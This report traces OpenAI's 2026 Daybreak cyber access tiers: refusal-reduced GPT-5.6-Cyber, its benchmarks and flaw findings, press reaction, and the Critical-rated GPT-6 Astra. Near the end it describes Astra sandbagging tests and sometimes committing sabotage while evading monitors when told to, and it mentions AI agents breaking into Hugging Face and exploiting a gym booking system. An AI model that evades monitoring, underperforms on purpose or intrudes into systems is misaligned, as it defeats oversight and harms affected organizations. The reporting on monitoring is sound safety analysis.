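As in June, the partner had to keep access to the underlying model in both cases. This let OpenAI reach many organizations without vetting them all. A hospital that would probably never qualify for Red could now benefit from it by hiring a partner for a penetration test. In early September, OpenAI said that defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. The program could benefit many more organizations, because partners' customers do not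 need their own approval.

The arrangement also put a partner between OpenAI and the organization whose systems the model was examining, which could improve checks on authorization. A penetration-testing company normally agrees in writing with its client which systems it may attack, while OpenAI might see only a server's name in a prompt. The partner can also ask the client about a doubtful target before an agent accesses it.

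But OpenAI has to trust the partner to do this well. It said safeguards could include defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight "depending on the work", but did not promise all of them for every job. With product integrations, a dishonest customer might also submit somebody else's software without the partner noticing. An attacker who took over a partner's account could find information about many clients' weaknesses in one place.

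On 11 August, OpenAI made both tiers available through Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. In April it had worried that it would know less about users who came through another company's platform. Companies using Bedrock still had to enroll in Daybreak Access, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), so Amazon could not decide who qualified for the models.

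## What GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained to do and what OpenAI measured

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests and to be better at finding zero-days and developing exploit chains. An exploit chain combines several flaws, and attackers often need one because modern software has several layers of protection.

These aims are separate, since a model may refuse to write an exploit it could write, or try and fail. In May, OpenAI pursued only the first aim with a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it described as "primarily trained to be more permissive". It pursued both in the full version in June and again in GPT-5.6-Cyber, which used a newer base model and reduced refusals much further.

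In the August announcement, OpenAI did not describe the training examples it used or how it decided which refusals to remove. OpenAI's developer page lists a knowledge cutoff of 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6-Cyber. To work on a flaw published after that date, the model has to search the web or get the details from the user.

### How often the model accepted advanced requests

To measure the change in refusals, OpenAI created an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. Its requests involve tasks such as developing exploit chains, bypassing login checks, and turning limited access to a system into fuller control. The score is the percentage of requests that a model completes. OpenAI ran every model at its highest publicly available reasoning level.

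| Model and access | Completed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% | 5.0% |

Sol's trained refusals account for nearly all the blocking on these requests. Blue lifts filters without changing the model, and it raised the completion rate by half a percentage point over standard access. Switching from Blue to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a different model, raised the rate by another 93 points. Out of 1,000 such requests, Sol would complete about 15 for an ordinary user and 20 for a Blue member, while GPT-5.6-Cyber would complete 950.

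The filters could still be effective, because Sol may refuse the same requests they would have stopped, in which case removing them changes nothing. To measure how much the filters could block by themselves, OpenAI would have to put GPT-5.6-Cyber behind them, and it reported no such test. The filters that remain in Blue may also cause a few of Sol's failures in that tier. OpenAI did not state how many requests the test contains, but if there are a few hundred, half a point is only one or two requests.

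GPT-5.5-Cyber's score helps explain why OpenAI wanted a new model. The model failed to complete 42.7% of these requests, even though its customers had already passed OpenAI's strictest vetting. Security researchers had complained to OpenAI about persistent refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber failed to complete only 5% of the requests.

The announcement includes one of OpenAI's comparisons, in which a user asked for a Mac program that would get around the operating system's protection for stored passwords and read Chrome's cookies, small files that can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. A red team might use such a program to show a client what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, and a criminal could use it to take over people's accounts.

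The user did not say whose computer the program was for, and the request is close to credential theft, which OpenAI's May rules blocked even for TAC members. In Red, OpenAI therefore has to rely on its vetting of the customer.

A higher completion rate is good only if the user should get help. OpenAI did not report how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses plainly criminal requests, so it is unclear whether training removed only the refusals that obstructed defenders. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 refusal scores for its coding models left out legitimate requests.

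### Why Blue can still be useful

OpenAI designed the test to measure how much Red reduces refusals and filled it with the kind of work for which it recommends Red, so Blue's 2% does not measure that tier's value for everyday defensive work. Sol is much less likely to refuse that work, for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so the filters account for a larger share of what gets blocked and lifting them can make a larger difference.

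The filters can make a large difference even when the task is to write an exploit. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 succeeded only with trusted access.

The contrast probably comes from the context the model is given with each request. An agent in ExploitGym works on a specified flaw in a contained environment, while a bare request for a program that reads someone's cookies includes no evidence that the work is legitimate. This would also explain how Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on a difficult exploit-development benchmark despite completing only 2% of the advanced requests in Blue. OpenAI did not publish a completion rate for everyday defensive requests, which would have been more useful to customers choosing between the tiers.

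### Why a completed request is not a successful attack

The Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate measures how often a model responds, as The Hacker News (2026) also described it. OpenAI did not say that it checked whether the resulting code worked. An exploit can fail because it contains a mistake, the target's owner has already fixed the flaw, or another layer of defense stops the attack.

GPT-5.6-Cyber's success rate is much lower when its exploits have to work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, a figure from OpenAI's November announcement of its next cyber model. The 95% result is therefore not the chance of a successful attack. Because the two tests contain different tasks, the ExploitGym score also doesn't mean that a third of the model's completed answers would succeed.

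### Mixed results on exploit development

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym than both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber. That seems to conflict with the published scores, because OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

A change in the test probably explains this. For the August results, OpenAI used a new internal version of ExploitGym and ran it in isolated environments with strict monitoring for misaligned behavior, which it had good reason to do after the Hugging Face incident. The version it used in July did not check whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so the June scores may include successes achieved by other routes. Scores can be reliably compared only when they come from the same version, and in such a comparison GPT-5.6-Cyber improved on GPT-5.5-Cyber.

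ExploitBench is a harder test of exploit development than ExploitGym. An agent has to turn a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit. It gets less information about the flaw, and more of the software's protections stay on, including the V8 sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker corrupts the engine's memory.

In the standard version of ExploitBench, an agent has 300 turns, or rounds of working on the problem. Sol with Blue access performed best under this limit and used fewer tokens. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns, but OpenAI did not report that it closed. The limit therefore seems to explain some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's weaker result. Sol was also a strong model to compare against, since OpenAI had reported at its release that it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third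 as many output tokens.

OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol and so uses more tokens. Customers pay for those tokens, and OpenAI charges twice the usual input price and 1.5 times the usual output price when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A team that uses GPT-5.6-Cyber for a long task that Sol would not refuse could pay for the extra reasoning and get a worse result.

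The Next Web concluded from the benchmarks that the specialized model was better at the narrow offensive task but not always at the surrounding work. Even that is too generous to the specialized model, because Sol did better on ExploitBench at the narrow offensive task of developing an exploit for a well-protected browser engine.

### Finding and reporting flaws

OpenAI also used two internal tests of how well models find flaws. In one, it gave each model the current release of an open-source project and asked for a technical report and proofs of concept with the greatest possible impact. It scored how serious the findings were, how accurately the model judged their severity, and the quality of the report. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than Sol with Blue access, and OpenAI attributed the difference to GPT-5.6-Cyber's specialized training.

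Accurate severity ratings help software makers decide which flaws to fix first. If a model rates every flaw as critical, the maintainers have to rank them themselves.

In the other test, Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing, the agent receives a project with at least one known flaw and an open-ended instruction to look for vulnerabilities. It earns points for finding severe, actionable flaws, whether known or new, and for providing a working proof of concept and a good report. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber both improved on GPT-5.5-Cyber, but Sol scored highest. OpenAI believed GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

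If OpenAI is right, users can work around the weakness fairly easily by asking for more detail or having Sol write the report. But a short report can leave out what a maintainer needs to reproduce the flaw. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better in the severity test, which also counted report quality, so its brief reports did not always outweigh its other strengths.

One early customer described a larger gain than the benchmarks suggest. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security testing company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. He also said it reasoned better about the practical limits on an exploit. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its announcement, and Atkinson did not describe the work in detail or say whether he had tried Sol with Blue access on the same problem.

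The results suggest that OpenAI succeeded much more clearly at making GPT-5.6-Cyber permissive than at making it more skilled. The model has some skills that Sol lacks, but for many tasks Red members mainly gain a model that refuses less. As with the May preview, restricting the specialized model therefore protects the public only to the extent that the general model's safeguards hold.

### The flaws in Chrome's V8 engine

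OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for unknown flaws in real software. They found two in V8 that an attacker could chain together. OpenAI reported them to Google privately so Google could prepare a fix before the details became public.

In the first flaw, CVE-2026-15903, V8 wrongly skipped a safety check while translating JavaScript into faster machine code. This let a malicious web page read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else. The attacker could then run code, but only inside a sandbox. The second flaw let an attacker escape the V8 sandbox.

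Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reported that the chain could escape the browser's sandbox, but OpenAI's claim was narrower. Chrome has another sandbox around the part of the browser that runs web pages, and an attacker who used both flaws would still have to escape it to take over the computer.

Google's records confirm much of OpenAI's account. Yip (2026), of Google's Chrome team, listed CVE-2026-15903 among seven security fixes in the notice for a Chrome update on 16 July, rated it high severity and dated OpenAI's report to 6 July. Google released the fix ten days after that report, and Chrome users had more than three weeks to install it before OpenAI described the flaw in August. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 in MITRE's catalog entry, *CVE-2026-15903* (2026), and listed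 no known exploitation as of 23 July.

Google's notice credits the discovery to OpenAI's Codex Security tool and does not mention GPT-5.6-Cyber. Google's and OpenAI's accounts can both be true if the researchers ran the model through that tool. OpenAI wrote that it did this work after the model finished training, so training must have ended by early July, about a month before the release.

Jungco (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* that Google had fixed one of the two V8 flaws, tracked as CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI gave no identifier for the other and did not say whether Google had fixed it.

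### The flaws OpenAI did not identify

The rest of OpenAI's findings were in software that it did not name:

- At least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system. Some of them formed a chain that let an untrusted app gain more control over the phone than it should have.
- Three critical flaws in a popular database, including a way for an attacker to run code on it remotely.
- More than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system that could let someone with limited access gain greater control.

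Withholding the names is normal while software makers prepare fixes, because attackers could use them to look for the same flaws. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the claims. OpenAI published only the counts, without the cryptographic hashes that Anthropic provided in April for many of its unfixed findings.

The kernel figure is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI did not say how many of the 400 flaws its researchers had confirmed by hand, or how many the model had produced working exploits for. A flaw that "can lead to" greater control may need unusual settings or a second flaw. Even if only a fraction proved serious, the kernel's developers would have a lot of work.

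In August, OpenAI was working with Daybreak partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix these flaws. Since then, it does not appear to have named the affected products or reported how many of the flaws their makers have fixed. CVE-2026-15903 therefore remains the best evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber's work led to a fix that protected people.

### High but not Critical

Before the release, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the same rating as Sol. OpenAI said the model had improved on some specialized tasks it was directly trained on, but not enough to reach Critical. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.

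The V8 findings are consistent with the rating, even though Chrome is well defended. The Critical threshold requires a model to work without human intervention, and in the V8 work, OpenAI's researchers directed the model at a target and checked its findings. The chain they described also did not get past Chrome's outer sandbox.

The rating therefore depends heavily on how much the researchers helped, which OpenAI did not say. If they only named the target and confirmed the result, GPT-5.6-Cyber was closer to Critical than if they had guided it through each step. The same question applies to the mobile, database and kernel flaws, which together with V8 cover four kinds of important software. OpenAI's rating is plausible, but its announcement did not include the results of the tests that supported the rating. OpenAI also did not mention any outside testing of GPT-5.6-Cyber before release, although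 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had helped test GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI promised to publish a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber with further evaluations "at a later date", but no separate card appears to have followed by early December. The GPT-5.6 card covered Sol, Terra and Luna when OpenAI introduced it in July. OpenAI published a card for the model's successor on the day of that model's release, 5 November, and linked to it from the *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement.

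## How the security press and practitioners received the expansion

News reports on the August tiers stayed close to OpenAI's announcement. Of 16 articles, posts and notices on the launch, seven added almost nothing to the announcement. These include *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026), *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) and a brief on the website OODA Loop that reused much of Axios' wording. The other nine added a judgment, advice or outside evidence, usually in a few paragraphs, and two of them included their own quotes from practitioners.

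Several reports also contained mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* said that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests defenders usually make when they analyze code or look for flaws. OpenAI's test used much riskier requests, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Sol was useless for everyday defense. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task, although OpenAI had reported that Sol did better on two tests. Both mistakes made the specialized model seem more necessary than it was. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* correctly listed tests on which Sol did better.

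### Why some defenders welcomed the tiers

The expansion was welcomed mainly because defenders had met high refusal rates from all the leading models, as Axios reported. Alex Goller of Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into segments, told Infosecurity Magazine that the two tiers were "a good first step" and that Blue fixed the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use leading models during the July intrusion. Blue fixes this gap only for organizations that OpenAI has approved beforehand.

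McCann (2026), in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, argued that controlled access gives companies' security teams time to learn what cyber-capable models do before they face one in an attack. McCann also described an AI assistant in Australia that exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system after its user asked for a place in a full class. Vetting the user would not have prevented this minor incident, because both the user and the request were ordinary.

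Fulgence Amegble, a network specialist at BestSelf Behavioral, told McCann that OpenAI was trying to help defenders without opening "a new distribution path for offensive misuse". He thought every AI company in this field now faced the same tension.

Reports of faster work came from companies that OpenAI had chosen. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps described a job that took less than a day after weeks of failed attempts. He also told OpenAI that fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum and spend more time checking their findings. That benefit is plausible, and benchmarks do not measure it. A researcher who has to reword a request several times loses time even if the model eventually helps.

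SpecterOps is also a Daybreak partner, as are many of the other companies that The Hacker News listed as having early access. These companies have the expertise to judge the model, but they may also sell services based on it. OpenAI chose which of their comments to publish, so its launch announcement was unlikely to include a company that had found the model disappointing.

### The timing of the release

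In explaining why the launch mattered, Axios first noted that OpenAI was releasing a more permissive model only days after slowing work on Astra. The article overstated the case when it reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", since OpenAI had said only that it could not rule them out. Jungco repeated the stronger claim.

The security company Strike was blunter, writing in a post about OpenAI's model that it had also warned for years that defenders were running out of time, but "without needing to launch a less-restrained model to prove it". It described the change as a deliberate removal of refusals, not a performance upgrade. The benchmark results are roughly consistent with that, though GPT-5.6-Cyber did improve at some tasks. Strike exaggerated how much had changed by calling Sol the previous model, when GPT-5.5-Cyber had already completed more than half of the same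 requests.

OpenAI answered that GPT-5.6-Cyber was below the Critical level and had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Releasing it while slowing Astra was therefore consistent with the company's policy.

Critics can make a stronger argument from the Hugging Face incident than from the closeness of the dates. OpenAI was still investigating how its agents had broken into another company when it offered customers a model trained to refuse less. In the announcement, it said it would add further security measures, including better monitoring, "in the coming weeks", and promised to prioritize alignment training and testing for later Daybreak releases. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.6-Cyber before finishing some of the safeguards it considered worth adding.

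The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had raised a related concern on 7 August, three days before the launch. According to The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter on AI, he asked about OpenAI training models for months while those models were coordinating exploits. His criticism concerned OpenAI's research, not Daybreak, but if the company missed this behavior on its own systems, where it can see almost everything, it may also miss it on a customer's. The monitoring OpenAI described on 18 August covered its own training and testing.

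### Trust in OpenAI's figures

Nearly all the coverage repeated the 95% completion rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which came from a test OpenAI designed, ran and scored. TechRadar said it could not independently verify the figures.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had made the broader complaint in April, after the UK AI Security Institute was unable to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards. It concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that this was no longer acceptable for models that posed real risks to national security. The complaint applies even more strongly to GPT-5.6-Cyber, since OpenAI mentioned no outside testing of that model and does not appear to have published the system card it promised.

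OpenAI also claimed that better models will help defenders fix their software in time. The Hacker News compared this claim with tests by the password-manager company 1Password, which had measured how well reasoning models repair known flaws.

| Result of the model's repair | Average share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without materially changing how the program behaved | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
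| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The tests involved models such as GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, not GPT-5.6-Cyber or Sol. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about OpenAI's long lists of newly found flaws. If a team accepted a model's repairs without checking them, more than half would leave its software no safer, and some would make it less safe. Daybreak has a person decide on each repair, which should catch many of the bad ones, but teams can then use the findings only as fast as people can review the repairs.

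### Who controls the model once it refuses less

Some commentators thought that the most important controls were now outside the model. Goller said that a model's guardrails had never controlled a defense. He said that a company needs to see what an agent is doing and what it can reach, and to divide its network so that a mistake in one part cannot spread. He praised OpenAI's advice on sandboxes and defined scopes, but pointed out that "enforcement lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". Goller had a commercial reason to make this argument, since Illumio sells products for this purpose. But the Hugging Face incident supports his argument, because the agents escaped through a weakness in the systems around them.

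Morris also observed that having fewer restrictions in the model makes the controls around the agent more important. Jungco thought GPT-5.6-Cyber would be most useful to teams that already supervise their testing closely, and advised other teams to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval.

Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, gave the most specific advice, which was for companies that manage security for others. Ticong said their contracts should name the systems they may test and the people who can authorize advanced actions, and that they should keep records so they can later review what the model did. Ticong warned companies without offensive-security specialists against treating Red as a shortcut into penetration testing and suggested hiring a specialist firm instead.

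OpenAI's vetting may not prevent that kind of misjudgment. An honest company could meet all of OpenAI's listed criteria and still lack the skill to supervise an exploit-writing agent.

All this advice also depends on the customer being honest. A company can use sandboxes and network limits to keep an agent within bounds, but a dishonest member controls those limits and can remove them. OpenAI can then rely only on its own vetting and monitoring and whatever refusals remain in the model. OpenAI responded that giving defenders access was worth the added risk.

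In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber as a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This partly answers Goller's objection by moving some of the control back into the model, but it also depends on the user setting an honest scope.

The launch also appeared in a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. The entry, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), cited possible misuse and future attacks. It is weak evidence of official concern, because an AI system wrote the summary and the site carries a disclaimer that its content does not represent the OECD's views.

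### A private company as gatekeeper

Most of the writing that objected to AI companies deciding who counts as a defender predates the August tiers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), published in June, argued that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Selective access lets OpenAI and Anthropic make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from criminals, as both companies consider going public. An AI company that refuses a security firm access may therefore be denying it a commercial advantage over its rivals.

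Fortune (2026) had described the same concentration of power in April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Some security experts and open-source developers told Fortune that the world would be safer if every defender could use the model. Their argument is strongest for open-source software, whose maintainers often have no company to apply on their behalf. But unless Anthropic could tell defenders from attackers, releasing the model to every defender would also have made it available to every attacker.

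*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, criticized Anthropic and the US government for restricting access, arguing that this reduces transparency, competition and individual choice. It also said that the government and industry leaders were putting resources into keeping models from bad actors while neglecting policies that would help society withstand attacks. The criticism of restricted access applies less to OpenAI's tiers, since anyone who meets the basic conditions can apply for Blue, but the tiers do not address the neglect of such policies.

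High token costs and changing rules also made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized businesses to use the most advanced American models consistently, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). The experts it quoted thought companies could defend themselves without those models. If they are right, small businesses lose less by being outside the program than OpenAI's warnings about a narrowing window suggest.

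OpenAI has responded by widening access while keeping its role in approving it. In August, it expanded its partner program. The next month, it announced $1 billion in subsidized access, along with training and technical help, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Subsidies can remove the problem of cost, but they also give OpenAI another decision to make about which defenders matter most.

### What applicants described

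Individuals often came to the program after a model blocked one of their requests. Liu, in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*, wrote on 12 August that OpenAI's models had blocked his security-related work until he enrolled. That day he received an email saying that he would also need Advanced Account Security and a physical security key by 1 September to use Blue. He published setup instructions for other members. His account supports OpenAI's claim that people outside large companies can join, and it also shows that the conditions could change quickly after they joined.

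The blogger jakubfras, who had also gained access as an individual, found OpenAI's announcements easy to mix up and wrote a guide to the different access routes, *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*. He called the individual route a "guardrail uplift" and noted that anyone who only wants to scan their own code can start with the Codex Security plugin, which doesn't require special access.

Approval did not always have a visible effect. In an April discussion of OpenAI's earlier expansion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one user said that completing verification seemed to unlock nothing in the API or Codex. A fault may have been the cause, but approval mainly reduced blocking, so someone who had rarely been blocked would notice little difference. OpenAI later published a troubleshooting page covering verification, account settings and missing models. In its onboarding guide for companies,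 it suggests starting with a limited defensive task.

These writers had all passed OpenAI's checks, so their accounts cannot show how many genuine defenders OpenAI rejected, or whether it treated independent researchers worse than employees of well-known companies.

### OpenAI's admissions compared with Anthropic's

Observers had been comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's access policies since the spring. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called OpenAI's approach more open than Anthropic's but "still carefully gated". Willison (2026) had seen less of a difference in April, because the best tools still required a separate application. By mid-June, Jonny Scott, head of cyber advisory at the IT company Phoenix Software, had argued for the narrower approach in *Why Anthropic’s closed approach may be safer than OpenAI’s*.

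By then Anthropic had partly opened access to its Mythos-class models. On 9 June it released one of them, Fable 5, to the general public. If a user asked about certain high-risk topics in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's safeguards sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so it would also reroute some legitimate security work. Anthropic kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for the organizations it had already admitted to Mythos Preview.

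Anthropic had no equivalent of OpenAI's individual identity check for defenders whose work Fable 5 rerouted. It was planning a formal trusted-access program but gave no date. Organizations had spent two months lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview, which more than 200 companies and governments had received by early June. Lobbying favors applicants who already know someone at Anthropic or have staff to make their case. But Anthropic had fewer members to monitor, and most were organizations with a reputation to protect.

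In June the Trump administration restricted Anthropic further by shutting down access to Mythos 5, and later let the company restore it for a limited group of government-approved organizations. Dozens of prominent security leaders warned that this could weaken American defenses, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said it set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its first release of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI made that model public within weeks. Government action therefore partly caused the gap between the companies in August.

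Anthropic opened its formal program in October, two months after the Daybreak tiers began. In November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, it described the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | GPT-5.6 Sol, with cyber filters | Fable 5, with some risky requests sent to a different model | Fable 5.2, with strong cyber and biology safeguards |
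| Less restricted access | Sol with fewer filters (Blue) or GPT-5.6-Cyber (Red) | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.2 |
| Who could get it | Individuals and organizations that OpenAI approved | Organizations that Anthropic had selected, later limited by the government | Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that applied and were accepted |

Scott's case for closed access was stronger in April, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Once Anthropic sold Fable to everyone, it relied on filters to protect the public, as OpenAI did with Sol. A strict admissions policy for Mythos could not stop an attacker who got past Fable's filters. The Fable and Mythos arrangement most resembles Daybreak Blue, because in both, approved users get the public model with fewer safeguards.

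## September to December 2026: Critical-rated models enter the tiers

On 1 September 2026, three weeks after opening the Blue and Red tiers, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had never rated a model that highly before. Astra was a general-purpose model meant for ordinary paying customers, and OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

### How Astra reached the Critical threshold

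OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on assessments led by security experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in its training data. It therefore tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra exploited these flaws to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit chain.

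The experts' work is more relevant to the threshold, which concerns zero-days in well-defended systems. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and chained them so that an attacker could run commands on a victim's computer if the victim just opened a web page file. GPT-5.6-Cyber's earlier chain in V8 did not get past Chrome's outer sandbox. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. When OpenAI announced the rating, it did not name the browser or the operating system. It also did not say how much the experts had helped, although the threshold requires a model to work without human intervention.

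The UK AI Security Institute later provided outside evidence that Astra can work alone. Since April the institute had built harder successors to "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way to break in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor released in November, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers tests for Critical cyber capabilities.

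Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so results from it cannot show that Astra meets a threshold defined in terms of many real systems. The institute also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which the public cannot do.

### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak Access, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At launch, Astra would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported.

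OpenAI first gave the Critical-rated model's advanced security capabilities to a small group of alpha testers. It promised that Blue members would get access later but didn't set a date. In August, approval for Blue had been enough to get OpenAI's best public model with most of its cyber filters lifted.

OpenAI had good reason not to open Astra to all of Blue at once. With Blue access, Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model OpenAI had reserved for Red a few weeks earlier. A full release would have given the broader tier the model that was better at developing exploits. The two tiers differ in how much OpenAI permits, and a new general-purpose model can be more capable than an older specialized one.

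For the public, OpenAI relied more on trained refusals than it had with Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests before any filtering, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of high-risk users to detect abuse spread over several conversations.

Astra's refusals can also vary by account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Earlier models' trained refusals were the same for everyone. OpenAI has described this control only as a way to make Astra stricter, and it still trained a separate, more permissive version for Red.

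OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for defenders.

### Watching the model as well as the user

Because a Critical model could do serious damage without a malicious user, OpenAI also monitored Astra for unauthorized actions. The monitoring covered all outside use of the model that involved tools, and OpenAI said it required significant computing power. Automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then be asked to review the action before Astra continues, while in the API the task ends.

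OpenAI warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, particularly long tasks, even when the work did not seem related to cybersecurity. Security teams often run agents through the API for hours, so an approved customer could lose an overnight scan because of a false alarm.

OpenAI reported several signs that Astra was better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behavior about half as often as Sol. In another test, OpenAI began each task just after auto-review, the second agent that checks risky actions, had rejected an action the first agent proposed. Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

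But Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI had not seen it hide messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol, but its ability to evade monitoring weakens the protection that OpenAI added in case it misbehaves.

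### One billion dollars for frontline defenders

On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI president Greg Brockman announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters. Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

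OpenAI committed $1 billion, a hundred times what it had offered defenders in February. It gave priority to these groups in the United States:

- water, wastewater and electricity utilities
- smaller banks that serve one community or region
- state and local authorities
- nonprofits, maintainers of open-source software and others with little money or staff for security

OpenAI planned to extend the program to partner countries within weeks.

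The commitment covers subsidized access to Daybreak's models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. It is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out, so a utility can't use it to hire a security engineer or replace an old control system. The credit will cost OpenAI less than $1 billion if its prices are higher than its computing costs. OpenAI wanted defenders to use the full amount within six months, by early March 2027.

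Organizations in the priority groups do not automatically qualify. Applicants describe what they protect and how the credits would help. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, says that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Eligibility was especially unclear for small open-source projects. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* noted that OpenAI had not defined which independent projects were eligible. Many have no legal organization that could sign a contract or pass a business check.

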